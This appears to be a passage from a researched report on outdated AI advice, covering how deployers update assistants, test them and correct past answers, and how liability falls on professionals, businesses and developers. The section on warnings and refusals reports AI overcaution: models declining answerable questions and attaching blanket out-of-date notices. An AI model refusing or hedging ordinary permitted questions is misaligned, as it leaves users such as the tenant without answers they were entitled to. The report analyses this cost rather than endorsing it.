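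A specific statement should avoid some of this damage, because the user learns which point to doubt and how to check it. Neither experiment tested a statement about the age of a rule, so this is still a prediction. A deployer could test it by randomly giving users one of the three wordings, with a current answer half the time and an outdated one the other half. The deployer should measure how many outdated answers people catch, how many current answers they wrongly reject, and how long they spend checking. Participants should learn the correct rule afterwards.

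### The cost of too many warnings and refusals

People stop reading warnings that rarely matter. Hospital software that warns doctors about drug interactions and doses is a well-studied example. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides were reasonable, because an alert can be correct in general but irrelevant to the patient. But a clinician who has dismissed dozens of irrelevant alerts may also dismiss an important one.

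A notice on every answer that "this information may be out of date" would usually accompany information that was still current. If 11% of remembered recommendations had changed, as in the estimate for an 18-month-old model, about eight out of nine notices would accompany a current recommendation. For legal rules with a 1% chance of change, 99 out of 100 would. If the assistant looks up a rule and confirms it, it can drop the notice, so the remaining warnings are more likely to deserve attention.

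Refusals do more harm because they leave the user without an answer. In the test by Guan and colleagues on revised guidelines, GPT-4o declined to answer far more often than GPT-4.1, and it lost nearly three correct answers for each outdated one it avoided. The models differ in other ways, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how many correct answers are lost through caution.

That exchange may be worthwhile for a drug dose, where an outdated answer can do far more harm than a missing one. It makes less sense for the tenant, who may accept the landlord's reply if the assistant refuses to answer. In the German statute study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 questions when it worked from memory, but a search would often have found the law. An assistant with a search tool should try it before declining, and then explain what it could not establish.

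### Whether disclosure satisfies the duty

Professionals may limit what they take on. The ABA's Model Rule 1.2(c) allows a lawyer to limit the scope of the work if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. The GMC tells doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence. A family doctor who refers a patient to a cardiologist has not failed in the duty to stay current. On this view, an assistant that explains what it checked and directs the tenant to a tenants' association has behaved as an honest adviser would. Many tenants cannot pay a lawyer, so they might otherwise get no advice.

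The opposing view is that disclosing out-of-date knowledge does not make someone competent. If a doctor put up an honest notice that they had read no guidelines since April 2026, patients would still want to know why. Similarly, a lawyer who limits the scope of their work must still be competent within it. The ABA's comment on Rule 1.2 gives the example of a short telephone consultation, which is a reasonable limit only if the time is "sufficient to yield advice upon which the client could rely".

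Consent is also doubtful when the disclosure is vague. A client can agree to a lawyer handling the divorce but not the tax return, because the client understands what is missing. A tenant who reads that training data ends in April 2026 cannot tell whether tenancy law has changed since then, or whether the model learned the change made the year before, so the tenant has not knowingly accepted the risk of an outdated rule.

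Whether disclosure is enough should therefore depend on what the service could reasonably have checked. A doctor cannot know an unpublished trial result, and an assistant cannot know when a tenancy ends if the tenant has not said. Disclosure is the right response to such gaps, and to a blocked website or a dispute between authorities, but it is a poor excuse for skipping a search of the Civil Code that costs one cent. Whether disclosure also limits liability is a separate question for the courts.

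Leaving the check to users is also wasteful. If 10,000 tenants each took ten minutes to confirm section 574b, they would spend more than 1,600 hours on a check that the deployer could do once a day for all of them. Many would not know where to look, and those with the least legal knowledge would be the most likely to rely on the old rule.

Referral has a similar limit, since it helps only if the user can reach the person or organisation named. A hospital doctor can call a pharmacist about a dose the assistant could not confirm. A tenant with no money and a deadline tomorrow may have nobody to call, and will probably act on whatever the assistant wrote. A service for people in that position needs to do more of the checking itself, because telling them what it checked protects them less.

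## Keeping an assistant current after release

When a deployer learns that a rule has changed, it has to update a service that people are already using. It can wait for the developer to retrain the model or use one of four quicker methods. The times below are rough estimates.

| Update | How it works | Time | Main cost | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The developer trains a new model on newer text | Months | Training, then retesting every product that uses the model | Old pages still outnumber new ones |
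| Fine-tune the model | The deployer trains an existing model further on examples of the new rule | Days | Preparing examples, and repeating the work for each new model | The model can recite the new rule but does not apply it |
| Edit a fact | Software changes the parameters behind one answer | Minutes | Specialist staff and access to the parameters | Other answers get worse |
| Refresh the documents | An editor replaces or relabels a document that the assistant retrieves | Minutes to days | Editors and monitoring | The assistant does not search, or finds an old copy |
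| Add a notice | The deployer adds the new rule to the model's standing instructions | Minutes | Extra text with every question | The notice reaches only one product |

Retraining can improve the model's memory of a whole field at once, but a deployer cannot schedule it, and a new release may not include newer information. Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, Fable 5.2, both have a June 2026 cutoff, so moving from one to the other does not help with a rule that changed in July. A new model may also answer old questions differently, so the deployer has to repeat its tests.

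### Fine-tuning on revised guidelines

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading sample questions and answers. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether this can teach a model new medical guidelines. They collected 125 real guideline changes and, for each of five models, chose 50 that the model did not already follow. They trained each model on one question and answer per change, then tested whether it could apply the same rule to a patient described in a few sentences.

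| Model | Correct on the training question | Correct on the patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | 16% |

For example, GPT-4o learned that the age for routine vaccination against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in healthy adults had risen from 60 to 75. It gave the new age when asked directly, but when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60. A deployer that tested the model only on the training question would have missed this error.

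The study's 19% average for updated knowledge covers renamed programming functions as well as guidelines. The OpenAI models could recite nearly all the new names but rarely used them correctly in code, and the Gemini models did not learn them. The average for guidelines alone is about 32%. Even that may be too high, because the researchers reported each model's best result from several lengths of training. But they used the default settings, and others might have worked better.

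Fine-tuned models also made little use of dates. After learning the temperature at a baseball game on 8 September 2024, GPT-4o gave the same temperature for 8 September 2025, which was then in the future. A model that learned Florida's two-year deadline through fine-tuning might apply it even to crashes that happened before the change.

All five models are now obsolete. More recent research has mostly used small open models, and the gains on medical updates are still modest, as the cancer-staging results in *Dense Clinical Contrasts* showed.

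### Editing individual facts

Knowledge editing is meant to change a model's answer to one question, however the question is phrased, without affecting anything unrelated. Its main attraction, described in *REPAIR* (2025), is that a correction takes effect immediately, without retraining.

Editing a model becomes less reliable as edits accumulate, because repeated changes to the same parameters gradually overwrite earlier ones, as *MEMOIR* (2025) explains. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a new method's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. The 308 medical guideline updates behind ChronoEvo contained between five and six revisions each on average, so eight updates would take a model past 40 edits.

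*EtCon* (2025) made better progress by fine-tuning a model on new facts, then using reinforcement learning to train it to use those facts in full answers. Its average scores ranged from 44 to 57 out of 100, while the next-best methods scored between 13 and 40. But it scored only 24% to 34% for leaving unrelated answers unchanged, which would be unacceptable in a clinical product. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the methods it compared became less effective over a long series of edits.

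A correct answer after an edit can also be misleading. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) calls this problem "surface compliance". GPT-4o's answer about the RSV vaccine is similar.

Some newer methods avoid overwriting by storing changes elsewhere. *MEMOIR* uses a separate memory module and handled 15,000 edits. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) selects relevant knowledge for each question and makes the model less likely to give its old answer. These methods are closer to retrieval than to rewriting the model's memory.

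The experiments used small models and mostly general facts, so the rates may not carry over to large models or to medicine. A deployer usually cannot edit a closed commercial model. Editing is also harder in law because the old rule often still governs older cases, so the model needs to keep both rules.

### Refreshing documents and adding notices

A document collection is the best place for most updates because it can hold both versions with their dates. OpenAI used a maintained source of this kind before the November 2026 US elections. According to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles voting rules with state and local officials, monitors them for changes and supplies them to ChatGPT.

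An updated source helps only when the assistant uses it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web on 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, respectively. The models answered the other 5% to 8% from memory, which is another reason to require lookups on such subjects.

A notice in the standing instructions works even if the assistant does not search. For Florida's deadline it could read:

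> The time limit for filing a negligence claim in Florida is two years if the claim arose after 24 March 2023, and four years otherwise. The assistant should ask for the date of the injury and open the statute before answering.

A notice of about 100 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) would cost $500 over a million questions, at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. A hundred such notices would cost $50,000, and nearly all of that text would be irrelevant to any one question. Notices therefore work best as a temporary fix. The deployer should remove each one after updating the collection and confirming that the assistant retrieves the new text.

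### A maintenance routine

Much of this work is administrative, and someone has to be responsible for it:

1. **Name an owner.** Choose one person for each subject, with a deputy, and let them switch off a feature without waiting for approval.
2. **Watch the issuing bodies.** Subscribe to their announcements and monitor their pages. Many official pages block software, so a person has to check those.
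3. **Log each change.** Record the old rule, the new rule, the start date and the cases that the old rule still covers.
4. **Make the change.** Add a notice if the rule is urgent, then update the collection.
5. **Test old and new cases.** Use the product that people actually use, and vary the wording.
6. **Withdraw what fails.** Decide in advance how many errors are too many. If the assistant still gives an old deadline, replace its answers about deadlines with a link to the official page.

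The new US standard deduction would produce this entry:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Standard deduction for a single filer |
| Old amount | $16,100, still correct for tax year 2026 |
| New amount | $16,600, from tax year 2027 |
| Test questions | "What is my standard deduction for 2026?" and the same question for 2027 |
| Deadline for the fix | Before 1 January 2027 |

One correct answer is weak evidence that a fix has worked. If an assistant still gives the old rule 10% of the time, a single test will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Twenty independent tests have an 88% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9²⁰).

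The owner should also repeat the tests on a schedule, because a product can change even when the rules don't. In about February 2026, during the research for States United's *AI and Elections*, Google AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links, more often for election questions than for others. A deployer that relies on another company's search or model could see a similar change without warning.

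### How many people get the old advice

A deployer can estimate the harm from a slow or incomplete fix. Every input below is an assumption, including that each user asks once.

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Users per day whose question depends on the new rule | 200 |
| Share who get the old rule before the fix | 30% |
| Days from the start date until the deployer notices | 20 |
| Further days to make, test and release the fix | 10 |
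| Share who still get the old rule after the fix | 5% |
| Share who act on the old rule without checking | 25% |

The number who get the old advice before the fix is:

200 × 0.30 × (20 + 10) = 1,800

About 450 of them would act on it. If the owner had a working notice in place one day after spotting the change, the first figure would fall to 1,260. If the owner followed the issuing body's announcements and released the fix on the start date, nobody would get old advice because of a delay.

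But after the fix, 5% of users still get the old rule. Over the remaining 335 days of the year, that adds up to 3,350 people, nearly twice as many as before the fix. Cutting that share to 1% would spare 2,680 of them, more than the delay affected. On these assumptions, a deployer that stops testing on the day of the fix misses most of the harm.

### What outside testers found before the US midterms

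Voting rules are a good test of whether an assistant is kept current because they change between elections and a voter cannot make up a missed deadline. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe repeated tests of seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features in Google Search. The testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

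In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The error rate on these questions was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

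It is unclear how well the Claude result reflects what ordinary users saw. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that the testers did part of their work through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the interface with the website and found similar results.

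Both could be right. Anthropic's April update describes standing instructions and a banner linking to a voter information service on Claude.ai, the company's own website and app. A business that builds a voting assistant on the same model has to supply its own instructions and banner. But a banner doesn't correct a wrong deadline beside it, so the answers could still have been equally inaccurate. A deployer should test its own product, because neither the developer's results nor an outside test of another interface can substitute for that.

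An earlier study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), distinguished outdated answers from other mistakes. In June, the researchers asked six chatbots common voting questions for ten states, with web search switched on. They judged 6% of the English answers outdated, another 6% inaccurate in some other way and 16% incomplete or unclear. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20% were outdated. The researchers deliberately chose difficult states, many with recent rule changes, and asked each question only once, so these are not typical national rates. The results do show that chatbots can give outdated answers even with web search on.

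Repeating a test can also show how a service's sources change. Over the autumn study, the services cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. ChatGPT's October results may mix two versions of the product, since OpenAI announced on 20 October that its voting-rules source was live.

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous outside monitoring so that the public can understand how AI affects politics. The autumn test also provides a narrower reason for monitoring. After NPR's questions, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and only another round of testing can establish whether it did.

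### What the FDA expects for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A significant change to a device can require a new application, which would make frequent updates impractical. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) therefore lets a company describe future updates in its original application. The plan has three parts:

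- the changes that the company intends to make
- how it will develop, test and release them
- an assessment of their effects

If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each. Some changes will still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For a device that applies blood pressure guidelines, a plan might let the company replace a threshold with the one in the society's next version after testing the device on patients above and below it. The plan would probably not cover adding advice on a new disease.

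The guidance was not written specifically for chatbots. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes questions about monitoring after release. It sets no new requirements, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). One idea is that the developer of a general model could file technical information with the FDA for device makers to rely on. The device makers would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

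For now, these rules do not cover most assistants that answer medical questions. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The rules usually do not apply to a general chatbot because its developer does not sell it for a medical purpose, even though many people use it for one. Federal law also exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. The exemption does not cover advice for patients, but the FDA often chooses not to enforce its rules against low-risk software. The FDA has no authority over AI legal assistants.

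A hospital with an exempt assistant can still write a change plan. Before an urgent change is needed, the hospital would have to decide which updates its staff may make alone, which tests each update must pass and which changes need a clinician's approval.

### Correcting advice already given

An update protects later users but doesn't correct answers the assistant has already given. Suppose someone hurt in a Florida crash on 1 April 2023 asked an assistant that June how long they had to sue, and it answered "four years" when the limit was two. If the deployer discovered the error and notified the person in January 2025, they would have had almost three months to file, but a message in May 2025 would have come after the deadline.

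An answer that was wrong when the assistant gave it is different from advice that was right at the time and became outdated later, such as a drug recommendation that a medical society has since withdrawn. The argument for a correction is stronger when the answer was wrong from the start, because the deployer made the mistake.

The ABA's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) requires lawyers to tell a current client about a material error, but finds no such duty to former clients. A user of an AI assistant who has an account and a continuing case is more like a current client, while someone who asked one anonymous question is more like a stranger.

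American product law looks instead at whether a warning would be useful. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement on product liability, which not every state follows, a seller may have to warn customers after the sale if a reasonable seller would. Four factors matter: whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify the people at risk and assume they are unaware of it, whether a warning can reach them in time to act, and whether the danger justifies the cost. (The EU's new product liability rules go further in one respect, by covering harm from missing safety updates.)

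The Florida claimant would meet all four tests if the service had the claimant's email address and a record of the answer. Someone who had asked about last year's tax allowance might fail the fourth. This leaves open whether courts would treat an assistant as a product at all.

Geneticists have debated for years whether to recontact patients when the evidence changes. A laboratory may report that a patient has a genetic variant of unknown importance, and new evidence may later show that it is harmful or harmless. In its 2019 recommendations, the European Society of Human Genetics said that recontacting patients with clinically significant news was justifiable and, where possible, desirable. It said that clinicians, laboratories and patients share responsibility for recontact, which should respect the patient's earlier consent. The main objection is practical, because clinics have limited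 staff and patients move, die or prefer not to know.

Software makes the staffing problem much smaller, since one program can send thousands of messages, but it makes the privacy problem worse. A genetics clinic already keeps a medical record for each patient. To correct its advice later, an assistant would have to keep people's questions about illnesses, evictions and divorces, perhaps for years, and a leak could do more damage than the outdated advice. Even an email correcting the advice can expose someone if a partner or employer sees it.

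Sending corrections can also cause false alarms. In the exposure example, 6,000 people asked about the rule before the fix, 1,800 got the old answer and 450 acted on it. If the service kept no record of its answers, it would have to write to all 6,000, and 70% of them would receive a correction to advice that had been right. People who get several such messages may ignore one that applies to them.

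A deployer can reduce both problems by offering to notify the user if the rule changes or the answer proves wrong. For those who accept, it needs to store only a contact address, the rule, the version it used, the relevant date and an expiry date. It can delete the conversation. For the Florida claimant, the subject line should reveal nothing about the case, and the message could read:

> In June 2023 we wrongly told you that you had four years to sue over your injury. For an injury on 1 April 2023, the usual limit is two years, which ends on 1 April 2025. We recommend contacting a Florida lawyer this week.

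A deployer should send a past user a correction when the assistant's answer was wrong at the time, serious harm is still avoidable, and the deployer already has a way to reach the user. It should not collect everyone's conversations for this purpose. If the rules change later, an optional alert is enough, because a permanent duty to follow every past user's case would exceed what most professionals owe. The deployer cannot contact anonymous users, so it can protect them only by getting the answer right the first time or telling them when to check again.

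## Responsibility when a professional or business passes on outdated advice

A person harmed by an outdated AI answer that a lawyer, doctor or business passed on will usually bring a claim against that adviser. It is harder to say how much of the loss should fall on the company that trained the model or the hospital that supplied the assistant. Most rulings so far concern statements that were invented or were never true, so applying them to a rule that used to be correct takes some inference.

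### Lawyers

The ABA's main guidance on generative AI is Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. It is advisory because each state enforces its own conduct rules. It warns that a tool trained on limited or outdated data may give unreliable or incomplete results. A lawyer who never asks about a tool's training cutoff is therefore ignoring a risk the ABA has identified.

Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts, for instance, may not need to reread every contract it summarises. Such testing is less useful where the law may change, because a tool that gave the right filing deadline in January can be wrong in July. The lawyer should therefore check each deadline against the statute every time.

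The lawyer remains fully responsible for the work, regardless of how much they check it. Supervising lawyers must also set policies and train their staff. A lawyer must not leave cite-checking an AI-generated brief to a paralegal alone (Reason, *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal*, 2026).

A lawyer who passed on a superseded statute would struggle to defend a malpractice claim under the test from *Smith v. Lewis*, since standard research would have found the new statute. The lawyer would have a better defence if the official text did not yet include the amendment.

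A 2026 case in Los Angeles shows how a lawyer can wrongly believe that an AI tool has checked its citations. Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga sued State Farm, her home insurer, after her family lost their house to a fire and unfinished repairs. Her lawyers discovered that State Farm's motions cited cases that did not exist. According to court filings quoted in CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, Jacquelene Robinson, one of the insurer's outside lawyers, had used an AI tool called Irys. She wrongly thought it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally. She confirmed seven nonexistent citations across eight filings.

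The lead trial lawyer, Kenneth Katel, wrote that he had not known about the AI but accepted full responsibility. The judge sanctioned the attorney who filed the motions $999.99, one cent below the amount that requires notice to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

These citations were invented, not outdated. An opponent who looks up an invented case finds nothing, but an overruled case would turn up, so the opponent would also have to check whether it is still good law. Brinsa notes in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that Irys's current documentation describes a separate "Cite Check" function that checks both whether a case exists and whether it is still good law. A law firm should find out which checks its product runs automatically and which a lawyer has to start, and should keep the results with the draft.

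Courts may treat members of a legal team differently. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief that cited AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

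### How a court would judge a doctor

A patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. If the doctor relied on an outdated AI answer, the court would ask whether a competent doctor in the same specialty and circumstances would have relied on it. The fact that the answer was outdated does not settle either point.

Responsibility would depend largely on how long ago the rule changed, how widely the change was announced, and how much damage the old rule could do. A doctor who missed a change published the day before is in a similar position to the doctor in *Crawford*, who missed a single article. If the manufacturer wrote to every prescriber a year ago, the doctor looks more like one who ignored repeated warnings. A doctor also has better grounds for relying on an answer that shows the current drug label and the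 date of the last check than on an undated paragraph.

Jurors may be fairly sympathetic to doctors who follow an AI system's advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* describes an experiment in which 2,000 US adults assessed doctors who had accepted or rejected such advice. Participants judged doctors less liable for providing standard care and for accepting the advice, even when it recommended nonstandard care. But the study concerned precision medicine, and a juror might be less forgiving of a doctor who could have looked up the current dose in a minute.

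### The learned intermediary doctrine

Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American law, a drug manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by giving adequate warnings to the prescribing doctor. Courts reason that the doctor knows the patient and can judge how the risks apply. Malpractice and informed-consent law then requires the doctor to explain those risks to the patient.

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) argues that the learned intermediary doctrine applies differently depending on who receives the AI's advice. If an assistant advises a doctor who makes the decision, the doctrine may still protect the developer from a claim that it failed to warn the patient. If a chatbot advises the patient directly, the basis for that protection disappears because there is no doctor to receive the warning.

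The developer's protection against claims over outdated advice would depend on whether its warning was adequate. Stating only the training cutoff would probably be too vague, so the warning should give the effective cutoff for drug doses and tell doctors to check the current label. The doctrine covers only warnings, so a patient might still claim that the product itself was defective.

Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, goes further and argues that the doctrine does not fit generative AI at all. The doctrine assumes that the doctor is well placed to assess the product's risks, but Xu argues that under normal working conditions the doctor is less able than the developer to detect a fluent but false answer.

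Etkin and Joralemon are more concerned about what doctors owe patients who have already consulted a chatbot. They cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medications because of it. Hospitals already have to ask what patients are taking, but the answer can leave out a drug a patient has stopped, or is considering starting, on a chatbot's advice.

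They therefore recommend that doctors ask every patient about AI advice, and they predict that failing to ask could come to look like a gap in the standard of care. The question takes little time, even in a short appointment already full of questions, and patients seldom volunteer the information. In a survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI. Asking would be particularly useful for catching outdated advice, because a patient who stopped a drug because of an old guideline may believe they are following the current one.

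### Whether doctors can check every answer

The main objection to holding doctors responsible is that they take the blame for a defect they cannot see. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable for following wrong AI advice "because I am the clinician of record", and did not know whether the hospital or software company would be liable too. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* argues that clinicians are very unlikely to be able to catch even most of an AI system's errors in daily practice, especially if their employer has told them that it performs better than they do. The paper does not measure how many errors clinicians catch.

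Time limits how many answers a professional can check. A doctor who asks an assistant 30 questions a day and needs three minutes to check each answer would spend an hour and a half checking them all. If five of the questions are about doses, checking only those would take 15 minutes.

The rule for deciding when an assistant should look something up resembles one in American negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. If checking a dose takes three minutes of a doctor's time, at a cost of $15, and would prevent a 1% chance of a $10,000 injury, the check is worthwhile because the expected loss is $100. Courts in medical malpractice cases usually compare doctors with their peers and do not ask juries to do this calculation, but the calculation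 helps explain why a duty to check doses is more reasonable than a duty to check everything.

Outdated rules are also easier to check than many other AI outputs. A doctor can compare a dose with the current label, but cannot see why a model flagged a shadow on a scan. The objection is much stronger when the assistant accurately quotes a real guideline and gives no sign that a newer version exists.

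Xu proposes moving part of the liability to the developer when an answer is false and potentially harmful, deceptive in its structure, and impractical for the doctor to verify. Xu's examples of deception involve fabricated evidence, such as a laboratory result that never existed. An accurate quotation from a superseded guideline might not count as deceptive, even though it could mislead a doctor just as effectively. A better test for outdated advice would be whether the developer or hospital could have discovered the change and told the doctor.

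No-fault compensation would pay injured patients without requiring them to prove whether the error came from the model, the hospital's documents or the doctor. But if every hospital paid the same amount into the scheme, a hospital that let its documents go out of date would save money at the others' expense, so contributions would need to reflect each hospital's record.

### Businesses and their chatbots

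A business that answers customers through a chatbot has no independent professional between it and the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel.

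Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied for the discount, but the airline refused it. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another, and awarded C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

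The decision does not establish whether the chatbot's answer was outdated or had always been wrong. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI, and that an inaccurate or outdated script may have caused the error. The tribunal's reasoning would apply whether the answer was outdated or always wrong, because a company that leaves an old policy in its chatbot has not taken reasonable care to be accurate. But Air Canada did not produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so the case did not test whether such terms could limit liability.

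A German court reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The company's chatbot had described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, aesthetic medicine and aesthetic treatments. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist. The chatbot's claims had never been true, and the website texts supplied to it contained no false statements about the doctors' qualifications.

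Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside contractor had built it, and that consumers know AI makes mistakes. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all three arguments. It treated the chatbot as a technical tool the company used to communicate with patients, and held the company responsible for its contractor. It also found that many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers.

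After the complaint, the company had quickly stopped the false claims by adding a new instruction and a keyword filter. The court took this as evidence that the company could reasonably have done so before launch. It ordered the company to stop making the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each future violation. The ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

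Later that month, a Munich court applied similar reasoning to a search engine. It held that AI-written overviews are the search company's own content, so the company is directly liable when they contain false and damaging statements about a business (LG München I, 2026). The statements in this case were also false rather than outdated.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for what their chatbots tell customers. That goes somewhat further than the rulings. The Canadian tribunal found carelessness, and the German court ordered a company to stop making false claims, an order that does not require fault. Neither decided what a company owes a customer who is physically injured.

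In the Hamm case, Aesthetify already knew its own doctors' qualifications, whereas a clinic learns of a new dose only if it watches for announcements. A clinic that passed on an outdated dose could therefore argue that it had no notice of the change. The Hamm judges' reasoning suggests that this defence would be weak for a clinic that invites questions about medication, because the judges expected health businesses to meet strict standards and anticipate obvious questions.

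DLA Piper had found no similar American ruling by June 2026. A California law, AB 316, already prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and other people's share of the fault.

### An outdated dose, from developer to patient

In a hypothetical case, the manufacturer of a blood thinner cuts the recommended dose for patients with poor kidney function from 10 mg to 5 mg a day and announces the change on 1 August 2026. A hospital's AI assistant uses a model with a June 2026 training cutoff and retrieves drug labels from a collection that the hospital last updated in July. On 12 November, a doctor asks the assistant what dose to give an elderly patient with poor kidney function. It answers "10 mg" and cites the July copy of the label.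 The doctor prescribes that dose, and the patient has a serious bleed.

| | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | That doses change after the cutoff, but not that this one would | Publish the effective cutoff for doses; train the model to follow current labels |
| Hospital | The new dose, from the August announcement | Replace the label, add a notice and test the assistant's answer |
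| Doctor | The new dose, from the announcement or the current label | Open the current label or call a pharmacist |
| Patient | Perhaps the new dose, from a leaflet in the package | Ask about any difference from the prescription |

The hospital appears most at fault because it controlled the collection and had 103 days to replace one document. The doctor's share of the fault would depend partly on whether the assistant displayed the label's date and whether the hospital had told staff that it kept the labels current. The patient could reasonably trust the prescription.

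The developer has a good defence here, because the model correctly reported what the hospital gave it. Xu notes that a hospital's instructions and documents may shift responsibility from the developer to the institution. The developer's share should be much larger if the hospital had supplied the new label and the model had still answered "10 mg" from its training data. It should also be larger if the developer had sold the assistant as always up to date.

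A doctor's review of every answer would be a weak defense for the hospital if doctors approve nearly everything. Xu gives the example of a triage chatbot whose "low-risk" ratings clinicians accept 99% of the time, and argues that such a system is close to autonomous in practice. A hospital can test its reviewers by inserting a known outdated dose into a training exercise and counting how many doctors catch it.

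*Beyond Automation* stresses that product defects, organisational failures and professional fault can have different legal bases, so a court has to assess each one separately. The patient must also show that the lower dose would probably have prevented the bleed. If the patient succeeds and a jury sets damages at $400,000, it might assign 60% of the fault to the hospital ($240,000), 30% to the doctor ($120,000) and 10% to the developer ($40,000).

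Some American states make each defendant pay only its own share. Others let the patient collect the full amount from any one defendant, who can then seek repayment from the rest. This protects the patient if one defendant has no money. A hospital is usually liable for doctors it employs, so it might owe $360,000. A contract between the hospital and developer can change who finally pays, but it does not normally reduce what the patient can claim.

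These shares of responsibility can't be worked out without records. Xu recommends a secure log of the model version, the documents it retrieved, the question and answer, and what the clinician did next. In this case, the log would show whether the old dose came from the July label or from the model's training, which would greatly affect the developer's share.

### Whether AI could raise the standard of care

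A doctor might try to avoid these risks by not using AI. Etkin and Joralemon cite legal scholars who have argued that this could itself become malpractice as the tools improve. American law has a precedent in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable. Judge Hand wrote that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

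The comparison is close because the radio's value was in supplying current information. Similarly, ABA Formal Opinion 512 says that lawyers may eventually have to use generative AI to complete some tasks competently, although it does not require them to do so now.

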